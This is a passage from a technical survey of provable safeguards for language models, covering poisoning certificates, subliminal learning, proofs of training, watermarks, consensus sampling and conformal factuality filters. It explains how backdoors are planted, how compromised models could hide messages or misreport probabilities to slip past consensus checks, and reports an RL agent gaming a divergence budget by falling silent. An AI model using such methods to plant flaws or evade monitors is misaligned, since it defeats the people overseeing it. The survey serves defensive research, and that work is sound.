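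The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so extra clean data did not dilute the attack. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The gibberish the first attack produced is a mild harm. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The experiments do not establish how many documents a subtler backdoor would need in a larger model.

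Differential privacy with ε = 1 gives no useful protection against 250 chosen documents. If the unit of privacy is one document, group privacy allows 250 documents to multiply the probability of an output by up to e^250, or about 10^108. A particular 100-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 1/8 has a probability of about 1 in 10^90, so the guarantee would allow the documents to make that passage almost certain. To keep the factor below 10, a developer would need an ε under 0.01.

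### Partition and vote

A different guarantee comes from voting. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) splits the training data into separate shards, as SISA does, trains a classifier on each and returns the majority answer. One planted document falls into one shard, so it can change at most one vote, however the attacker wrote it.

Suppose 11 models vote, eight for A, two for B and one for C. An attacker who controls one model can switch its vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead by two. Two planted documents can narrow the vote to six to four, so A still wins, but three can produce a tie. In general, k documents cannot change the answer if the leader is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes.

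The developer can compute the margin on any prompt without identifying the planted documents. The rule also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, because the models vote on the prompt with any trigger included. But the certificate guarantees only that the answer is the one the models would have given without the planted documents, and that answer could still be harmful for other reasons. Because the margin varies by prompt, a guarantee for every prompt requires the system to refuse whenever the margin is too small.

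To withstand 250 documents, the vote needs a lead of 501, which requires at least 501 models. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model among 501 models, each shard would have about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

How much protection partition-and-vote gives depends on the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted training images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10. A better scheme may not offer much more protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the models learn from as little data as possible.

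### When the output is a long text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes two difficulties with having models vote on text. If planted documents change one token, every later token may change too, so a certificate for the tenth token is valid only if the first nine are also secure. If the models vote on whole answers instead, each model words the answer slightly differently, so no answer has a clear lead.

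The models therefore vote on each token in turn, or on short phrases. The certificate for a text is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens, so one close vote weakens the certificate for the whole text. With 20 models, simple voting certified an average of about six tokens when one training example was altered, and at most half a token when nine were. A run-off vote between the two leading tokens raised the average for one altered example to about eight.

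A certificate can tolerate more planted documents and cover more tokens if it only rules out a particular harmful text. In the example with 11 models, an attacker who wants answer D, which has no votes, needs four planted documents even for a tie. For chosen harmful answers, Ghitu and Wicker certified an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one altered example, and eight or nine tokens against nine altered examples. But each certificate covers one exact wording, so a paraphrase needs its own, whereas the event bound covers every wording.

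The method works best when there are few possible answers. In one experiment, 500 models each learned from 100 examples to choose among 150 software tools. In the median test case, an attacker had to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to force a wrong choice, which is nearly the highest guarantee possible with 500 votes. The models chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running them one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for a single model, although running them in parallel would avoid the delay.

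The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could be in every one of them.

### Influence that no filter can see

Developers often try to keep out bad influence by filtering the data for unwanted content. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that have no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

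1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and the preference still passed to the student model. It also reports that in chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, a preference that reached the first student faded only slowly.

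Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when they tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it in a small model without LoRA. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, although Cloud and colleagues had not found it between independently initialised models.

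The effect was much weaker when the teacher and student had different architectures. When both were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students were more likely to name the animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among that 97% was 35 percentage points. With different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. In Pythia, random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number preserved 40% to 92% of the effect, so an inspector looking at individual lists would find nothing wrong.

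A bound on influence does not have this blind spot, because its proof depends on the number of documents, not their content. But Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per student, far too many for group privacy or a vote to handle if each document is a separate unit. A developer could instead treat everything from one supplier as a single unit, or put it all in one shard, where it controls only one vote. Either approach requires reliable records of where each document came from. Both also miss a channel that Tang and colleagues tested, in which the student generates the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to it. To cover this channel, the developer has to count the teacher as a source, even though it wrote none of the training documents.

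### Proving how training ran

Every guarantee so far assumes that the developer trained the model as described. To let others check this, the developer can keep a transcript of the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) lists its contents as the training code and settings, the sequence of data batches, and snapshots of the weights at regular intervals. The developer publishes a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the item. This commits the developer to the transcript without revealing its contents. A checker then uses an isolated computer to repeat the training from one snapshot to the next, and rejects the transcript if the resulting weights differ too much from the recorded ones.

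Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) add two safeguards in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. This makes it harder to pass off weights that have already learned something as a random starting point. The checker also looks for temporary overfitting, which is a model's tendency to do unusually well on data it has just seen. If a listed batch does not show this effect, the developer probably did not train on it. These checks caught all the attacks then known against an earlier scheme, but they give statistical evidence rather than a proof.

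A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model was trained on the data the developer committed to, without revealing the data or the weights. The developer commits to both and expresses the training computation as equations between whole numbers. The proof shows that the committed values satisfy all the equations. Forging a proof is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checks the proof for an entire fine-tuning run in 0.18 seconds.

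Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it. The table combines figures from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step of ordinary training | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
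| VeriDP | Clipping and noise in DP training | 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example |
| VeriLoRA | Each step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's error on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

The largest proofs of training steps cover LoRA fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model, and they take about 1,000 times as long as the training itself. A run of 10,000 steps would take about 40 minutes to carry out and 29 days to prove, at 249 seconds per step. The proofs do not cover how the developer trained the base model.

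A proof of DP training would be the most useful for limiting outputs, because the DP theorem guarantees a limit on outputs if clipping and noise were applied correctly. But VaultGemma's training involved about 52 billion clipped gradients. Proving them at 8.5 seconds each would take one processor core about 14,000 years, and VaultGemma has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest model in the VeriDP tests.

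zkLLMPoT is much cheaper because it skips the training steps. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The order matters, since the developer can no longer adjust the weights to suit the text. The cost does not depend on the length of the training run, but the proof does not show which data produced the model. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an approved dataset through signed records, and likewise avoids proving every training step.

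### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A developer with a verified transcript can prove that training used a document by revealing just one entry, but proving that training did not use it requires accounting for everything that shaped the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could cheat by training on private data first and then on the declared dataset. An accurate record of the second stage would omit the first, so the transcript has to start from random weights.

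The whole transcript also has to be true. Suppose it has 10,000 segments and one is false. Checking 100 at random misses the false one 99% of the time, and checking all of them means repeating the whole training run. The 250 planted documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens. If the largest training run in those experiments were recorded in 10,000 segments, the documents would fill less than 2% of one segment. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer who invented most of the transcript, but bad at ruling out the use of one small dataset.

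With a complete zero-knowledge proof, the developer could search the committed data and prove that a text is absent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights and then answers auditors' questions about them. But a search for the text misses translations, summaries and output that other models derived from it. The developer can therefore prove only that certain strings do not occur in the data, which is weaker than proving that the work had no influence.

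As with DP, inspecting the finished model cannot settle how the developer trained it. Many people nevertheless try membership inference, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a text, such as unusually low error on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the accuser cannot know how often the test gives a false alarm. Measuring that rate requires models trained the same way without the text, and an outsider does not know the rest of the data and cannot afford to retrain. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that such tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble something in the training data. A negative result does not prove that a document was left out, because a model can be trained on it without becoming noticeably better at predicting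 it. Cryptography does not help here, since a proof from zkLLMPoT could certify the low error but not its cause.

Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that work: extracting the text itself, watermarking data before publication, and planting strings called canaries. An author could, for example, pick one of 1,000 random strings, hide it in a web page and keep the other 999 secret. Because the choice was random, a model that has never seen the page has exactly a one in 1,000 chance of predicting the hidden string best. The probability of this happening by chance on ten pages, with separate random choices, is 10^-30. The author needs no knowledge of the model's other data, but has to plant the strings before the developer collects the pages. All three methods can prove only that training used the data.

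### Marked outputs

A watermark uses the same kind of deliberate randomness to show that a text came from a particular model. In a common design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into two random halves at every position, and favours tokens from one half. Someone with the key can test a text for the watermark by counting how many of its tokens fall in the favoured half.

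The developer can prove a limit on false alarms that holds for any kind of writing, including poetry, legal contracts and the output of other models, because the randomness comes from the key. If the writer did not have the key or use the model, each token has a 1/2 chance of falling in the favoured half. The chance that a 200-token text has 140 or more favoured tokens is then less than one in ten million, provided that the detector counts repeated phrases only once.

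Nobody can prove in general that the mark survives editing, because a person or an unmarked model can rewrite the text with tokens that don't depend on the key. A guarantee is possible only for a limited number of edits. Replacing one token can lower the count of favoured tokens by two, because it also changes how the key divides the vocabulary for the next token. If a marked text has 170 favoured tokens and the threshold is 140, the mark survives any 15 replacements. A thorough paraphrase makes many more, so the absence of a mark is no evidence that a human wrote the text.

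If the public needs the secret key to check for watermarks, anyone can forge them. The Berkeley dissertation *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* constructs the first watermark for language models that anyone can detect but only the key's owner can create. It also shows that a publicly detectable watermark for images can in theory withstand editing. The construction needs an embedding model that converts an image into a list of numbers and keeps those numbers stable when someone edits the image. The dissertation concludes that current machine learning cannot provide a robust enough embedding model.

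## Agreement among models and trusted references as limits on any unsafe output

The secret randomness behind a watermark can also hide messages. A compromised model could hide someone's credit card number in a picture of a horse, or write a long program with a security flaw known only to an attacker. Inspecting the output cannot reliably reveal such harms, but the event bound can still limit them if a reference model almost never produces them. Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling uses several models together as the reference, and nobody has to know which of them are safe.

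### How consensus sampling works

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. For each prompt, a program runs up to R rounds:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It computes the answer's probability under every model.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
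4. If it rejects the answer, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, and the user gets no answer.

The table shows two answers that five models might give when s = 3. Models 4 and 5 are compromised and often produce the same text with a hidden message.

| | Ordinary answer | Answer with a hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under models 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4 × 10^-20 | 2, 3 and 4 × 10^-20 |
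| Probability under models 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 × 10^-20 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average of the three smallest | 3 × 10^-20 | 3 × 10^-20 |
| Average of all five | 4 × 10^-20 | 0.2 |
| Chance of acceptance | 75% | 1.5 × 10^-19 |

Both answers may look equally harmless to a reader, and only their probabilities differ. With two models and s = 1, the accepted answers follow the same distribution as those of CP-Δ, the copyright method that inspired this one.

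### Why the risk stays low

Let U be any set of unsafe answers, and call the probability that a model's answer falls in U its risk. The proof has three steps:

1. A round draws an answer y with probability equal to the average over all k models, then accepts it with the ratio above. The overall average cancels, so the round returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values.
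2. For each y, this is at most the average over any fixed group of s models. Take the s models with the lowest risk and add up over all y in U. One round then returns an unsafe answer with probability at most the average risk of those s models.
3. There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average.

Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. It is an event bound whose reference is the average of the safest s models and whose divergence is log₂R bits. It holds for every prompt and every set U, and it requires no assumptions about the other k − s models. If three of five models have an average risk of 10^-8 and R = 100, the system's risk is at most 10^-6, even if the other two always produce something unsafe. In that case, picking one of the five at random would give a risk of at least 40%.

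If a single round returns an answer with probability Z, the system abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. With R = 100, that is 0.6% when Z = 0.05 and about 37% when Z = 0.01. The system often stops before the last round, so the risk limit can be tightened by replacing the multiplier R with its exact value, (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z. For R = 100, this is about 20 when Z = 0.05 and 63 when Z = 0.01.

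Compromised models cannot force the system to abstain if most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap. In the example, the overlap of the three safe models is the smallest of their three probabilities for each answer, summed over all answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that Z is at least this overlap divided by s. If the overlap is 0.15, Z is at least 0.05, whatever the other two models do.

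The paper also proves that no other method has a better trade-off. Any different sampler that abstains no more often has a larger worst-case multiplier across the possible choices of which s models are safe. For a sampler that always answers, the multiplier is at least 1/Z, which is also the factor in the bound for CP-Δ.

The drawback is that the system rejects an excellent answer if only one model could have written it. Kalai and colleagues defend this with the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST made a standard. It looked like the best design at the time but turned out years later to contain a backdoor planted by the US National Security Agency.

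The proof also assumes that each model's answers follow the probabilities that the program computes. Suppose a compromised model always writes the same harmful text but reports the tiny probability that the safe models assign to that text. The reported probabilities are then about equal, so the program accepts the text nearly every time it picks the compromised model. The operator therefore has to compute the probabilities from the weights and draw the samples with its own random numbers. A company that only rents access to other companies' models cannot do either.

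### Hidden messages and backdoors

The limit on hidden messages can also be stated in bits. Kalai and colleagues show that consensus sampling gives the same results as a procedure that first draws R answers from the safe models alone. The compromised models affect only which of these answers, if any, the user receives. This choice among R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 6.7 bits for R = 100. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so one answer cannot carry it, although many answers together could.

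In the first of two experiments, the answers were strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every bit at random, and the other produced ones 52% of the time. A third source fixed up to 16 secretly chosen positions to spell a message. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more than short ones, as the theorem predicts. A random string contains a given one-bit message half the time, so there is nothing unusual to suppress, but it contains a given 16-bit message only once in 65,536 tries. With more rounds, the algorithm abstained less often. The two safe sources overlapped by about 87%, far more than language models do on long texts.

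The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a made-up card number in each picture. The third source's pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned a picture from the third source, whereas picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds.

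With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The task was also easy because the safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out as much as possible. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the mechanism works on real image models.

The theorem covers backdoors in the same way. If s of the models respond safely to a prompt that contains the trigger, the system's risk on that prompt is at most R times theirs. To defeat this guarantee, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, or at least three of the five in the example. Partition-and-vote certificates tolerate a limited number of planted documents, whereas this theorem lets an attacker control everything about the other k − s models. Voting can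 still help in practice beyond what its certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker report that it reduced the success of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

### Harmless models may share few answers

Consensus sampling is only useful if the safe models could have written the same answers, and small differences in style add up over a long text. Suppose two harmless models differ only in punctuation. At each of 100 places, one uses a comma 60% of the time and the other 40%, regardless of earlier choices. Their output distributions overlap by about 4%. With 400 such places, the overlap falls to about 0.005%, and consensus sampling with these two models and s = 1 would need about 18,500 rounds for a 63% chance of answering.

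Kalai and colleagues expect good models to overlap more than this, because a model that has seen commas in the first half of a text will probably continue with commas. But they acknowledge that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained by the same method, and regard this lack of overlap as the main obstacle. It is less of a problem for short, tightly specified answers, such as answers to yes-or-no questions, where models that agree also overlap.

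One proposal for longer answers is to have a small model, too weak to plant subtle harms, write the text using short hints from stronger models. But the hints become part of the prompt, so a malicious hint could raise the small model's own risk. The operator can also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, capping the result at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but it multiplies the risk limit by 2^L and lets L more bits leak.

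Another approach is to look for agreement at each token instead of over whole answers. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each supplier's data. To generate new training answers, they take the lowest probability that any copy gives each possible next token and rescale these values to sum to one. They then train a fresh model on those answers. They assume that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

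In one test, two datasets each taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One dataset also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles, both passed on through lists of numbers. The final model kept the jokes and largely lost the preferences. In another test, the final model kept its ability to classify users' requests and gave less of the unsafe medical advice that the fine-tuning had introduced. The final model takes little compute to run because it replaces the whole group. However, it has no output guarantee, because no theorem links it to the answers it was trained on and, as with CP-Δ, taking minimums token by token can let through a text that a whole-answer comparison would block.

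Narang and colleagues also show why staying close to several models in KL divergence is a poor substitute for agreement. Suppose one model makes a token 100 times as likely as before and another leaves its probability unchanged. Depending on the direction of the divergence, minimising the total KL divergence from both gives either their arithmetic mean, which makes the token about 50 times as likely as before, or their geometric mean, which makes it at least 10 times as likely. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities leaves the token's probability unchanged before rescaling.

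### Weaknesses that all the models share

The theorem multiplies the safe models' risk by R, so that risk has to be tiny for the limit to be useful. This is plausible for hidden messages, which an honest model would produce only by an extraordinary coincidence, but not for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. In a November 2025 talk on the method, Kalai and colleagues put the chance of jailbreaking a current model at perhaps 5%. With R = 10, the limit would be 50%. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once, so there may be no safe models for those prompts.

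Independent development makes shared flaws less likely. If each of five models has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others, the chance that three or more contain one is below 1%. If all five developers collect the same poisoned web pages, that chance could be 10%. This is a realistic concern because Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested.

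Models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that wrong answers coincide more often when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Neither result measures shared backdoors, but both suggest that an operator cannot assume that models are independent. Choosing more similar models would increase their overlap but probably also the number of flaws they share.

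### Always giving an answer

Frequent abstention makes a system hard to use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. The method runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it selects up to s of the rejected answers, taking those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the answer with the largest sum.

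Their risk limit is

R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the probability that the fallback answer is unsafe. Cui and colleagues call the second term negligible, because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. But it is small only if R is much larger than 1/Z, and ordinary consensus sampling would then hardly ever abstain anyway. With Z = 0.01 and R = 100, the limit is 100μ + 0.37ρ, and the proof puts no useful limit on ρ.

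An attacker can exploit the fallback. If R is no larger than s, every rejected answer passes the fallback's first step. If a compromised model gives one long harmful text a probability of 1, the second step selects that text whenever the program has drawn it, because every ordinary text of that length has a tiny probability under every model. A different fallback could not restore the original guarantee, because the 1/Z minimum applies to any sampler that always answers.

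*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports how many responses in its experiments came from safe models. Its table also gives the share from unsafe models, which is the remainder after safe responses and abstentions.

| | Consensus sampling | Reliable consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than half the models unsafe** | | |
| Response from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
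| No response | 71.8% | 0% |
| **Unsafe models collude** | | |
| Response from a safe model | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| No response | 83.0% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in safety, but their measure counts every abstention as a failure. A user of the new method receives far more responses from safe models, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. Which matters more depends on the harm. The new method may be better for a homework helper, but in a system that writes security software, an abstention does much less harm than a planted flaw. The researchers also simulated the unsafe models by altering safe models' probabilities, and did not check whether any particular response was harmful.

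Another version excludes the model that gave the highest probability to an answer later judged unsafe, and it identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. It requires someone to recognise the unsafe answer, so it does not help with hidden messages.

### A small model of the permitted subject

An operator whose system has a narrow purpose can use a simpler reference. A hospital's chatbot should answer medical questions and nothing else, so a model that has only ever seen medical text is very unlikely to explain tax fraud. Emde and colleagues adapt CP-k for this purpose. Their method, VALID, draws an answer y of N tokens from a capable model L and accepts it if

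log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ cN,

where G is a small guide model and c is an allowance in bits per token. After T rejections it abstains. An accepted answer is at most 2^(cN) times as likely under L as under G, so the system returns any particular y with probability at most

2^(cN) · T · G(y).

This limit does not depend on the prompt x.

Suppose c = 5, T = 1 and the guide gives each token of a text on tax fraud a typical probability of 2^-12. The limit then falls by a factor of 2^7 with every token, to about 3 × 10^-11 for a text of five tokens and 2^-350 for one of 50. If the guide gives the tokens a typical probability of 2^-5 or more, there is no limit.

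Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. When they set the allowance so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, the limit was below 10^-10 for 95% of off-topic texts. In the medical test, the capable model was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Without restrictions, the model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The score fell to 66.7% when every off-topic text in the sample had to have a limit of 10^-5 or less, and to 47.7% when the limit had to be 10^-10 or less. The busy service described earlier, which needs about 10^-9 per request, would therefore lose much of its usefulness.

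The guide could not replace the combined system, because it answers medical questions much worse, but it only has to distinguish medical text from other text. It therefore cannot separate good medical advice from bad, and may rate a dangerous dose as typical as a correct one. It also evaluates the answer without the question. "Once a year" is a good reply to someone who asks how often tax returns are due, but a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower.

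An attacker can also ask the capable model to begin its answer with a string of characters after which the guide assigns a meaningful probability to almost any text. The theorem still holds for the resulting answer, but the limit may be much weaker than for the answers in the operator's sample. Emde and colleagues consider the attack difficult because the attacker cannot see the guide's probabilities and the guide was never trained on instructions for, say, building a bomb.

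VALID does not protect against hidden messages, because the divergence it allows from the guide grows with the length of the answer. At five bits per token, a 100-token answer may diverge by 500 bits, more than enough to hide a 67-bit card number in on-topic text. Consensus sampling with R = 100 allows 6.7 bits at any length.

### When the reference is a learned imitator

A guide model learns from examples of permitted text. For AI agents, developers often want a reference model trained to imitate trusted people. They then train the agent to earn a reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from that reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, explains how this can fail.

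An imitator trained only on people's actions in familiar situations cannot predict with certainty what they would do in a new one, so it must assign some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose it assigns 1% to a certain harmful action. It is still a good model of the people, in that their behaviour has a small KL divergence from its predictions. But an agent that matches the imitator exactly will take the harmful action 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the people is infinite even though its divergence from the imitator is zero. Using max divergence instead would not help, because the resulting bound on the harmful action's probability is a multiple of the imitator's 1%, not of the zero the operator had hoped for.

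The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it has seen, and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people's actions well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward by any means.
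3. The second program needs only a few extra instructions. If they take Δ bits, its weight is at least 2^-Δ times that of the first.
4. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no data from before the event can separate them.
5. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to the second program's behaviour permanently, at a total cost of only about Δ bits of divergence.

More training data barely helps, because it can only rule out events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest new event grows extremely slowly as the data grows.

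In an experiment, the language model Mixtral served as the imitator, and the agent played a teacher talking to a student. The more positive the student's replies were, the more reward the agent earned. Its KL divergence from the imitator was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and silence counted as neutral. The first few empty replies used much of the 20 nats. After that, the imitator also assigned high probability to more silence, so further empty replies added almost no divergence.

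A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator would do with a probability of 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases. The harm was mild, and today's imitators are far from the ideal one in the theorem. But the experiment supports measuring divergence over a whole episode, because a small allowance per token can add up to enough for a complete change of behaviour at the start.

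The proposed remedy is to use the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps every explanation of the trusted people's behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the smallest probability that any of these explanations assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. An agent that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the trusted people, and an action they would never take keeps a probability of zero.

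This resembles consensus sampling with s = 1, except that the imitator asks for help instead of abstaining. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time, although the requests may never stop. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model. A group of separately trained models could approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a mistake would be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible explanation. If every model in the group gives a harmful action some probability, the minimum of those probabilities is also above zero.

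## Bounds that hold on average or under a model of the world

Consensus sampling and the copyright methods need a reference model that almost never produces the unwanted output. Nobody has such a model for factual errors. A developer can exclude a particular novel from the training data, but excluding false statements would not prevent factual errors, because the model would still guess wrongly about things it has not read. Offensive text is also hard to define as a set of outputs, since the same sentence may be offensive in one conversation and harmless in another. Researchers have proved weaker limits for such behaviours. Some hold on average over the questions people ask, and others hold only if a mathematical description of the world is correct.

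### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, limit factual errors by deleting the claims that are most likely to be false. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any confidence score into a guaranteed error rate:

1. The developer collects n questions like those users will ask, has the model answer them, and splits each answer into short claims.
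2. A program scores every claim. One score that worked well counts how many of five fresh answers to the same question support the claim.
3. People label each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest safe threshold, which lies just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
5. The developer sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate.
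6. When a user asks a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold and joins the rest into an answer.

Suppose there are 99 labelled answers and α is 10%, so the developer picks the 90th-lowest threshold. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, this threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99. In 90 of those 100 positions, it is no higher than the chosen threshold, and everything left in the answer is true.

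The probability that every remaining claim is true is at least 1 − α. If no two thresholds are equal, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. It assumes nothing about the model or the scores, so the bounds would hold even with random scores. The system would then have to delete most of what the model wrote, however.

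The guarantee is an average over questions, so answers about obscure people may fail far more often than answers about famous ones. It is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the true success rate of the chosen threshold varies from set to set with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With n labelled answers, the error rate α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so an error rate of 10^-9 would take about a billion labelled answers.

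The same calibration would work for offensive text if people labelled passages as offensive or not. The guarantee would then be about offensiveness as those people judged it.

### How much text is left

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections and checked the claims by hand. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from roughly a quarter to 80%, but the filter removed about half of the claims. For questions typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount and the filter removed only a tenth. In one problem, GPT-4 had to add i^5, i^-25 and i^45, and it got the second term wrong. The filter deleted that step, so the user had to work out the missing term.

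The method did much worse in later tests on other answers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues, which adjusts the threshold to the question, and with the paper's own method, MACI.

| Share of claims kept | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 80% target | 6% | 56% | 71% |
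| Medical questions, 90% target | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical questions, 95% target | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies, 80% target | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 95% target | 1% | 6% | 13% |

In the original method, a single false claim with a high score determines the threshold for a whole answer, and enough such answers raise the threshold for all answers. MACI instead ranks the claims by their estimated probability of being true and multiplies these probabilities until the product falls below a calibrated cutoff. If the estimates are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.7, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, and a cutoff of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. The estimates combine ratings from three language models. MACI also calibrates separately for each group of questions, so its guarantee holds within each group. The developer must define the groups in advance and have labelled answers for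 each one.

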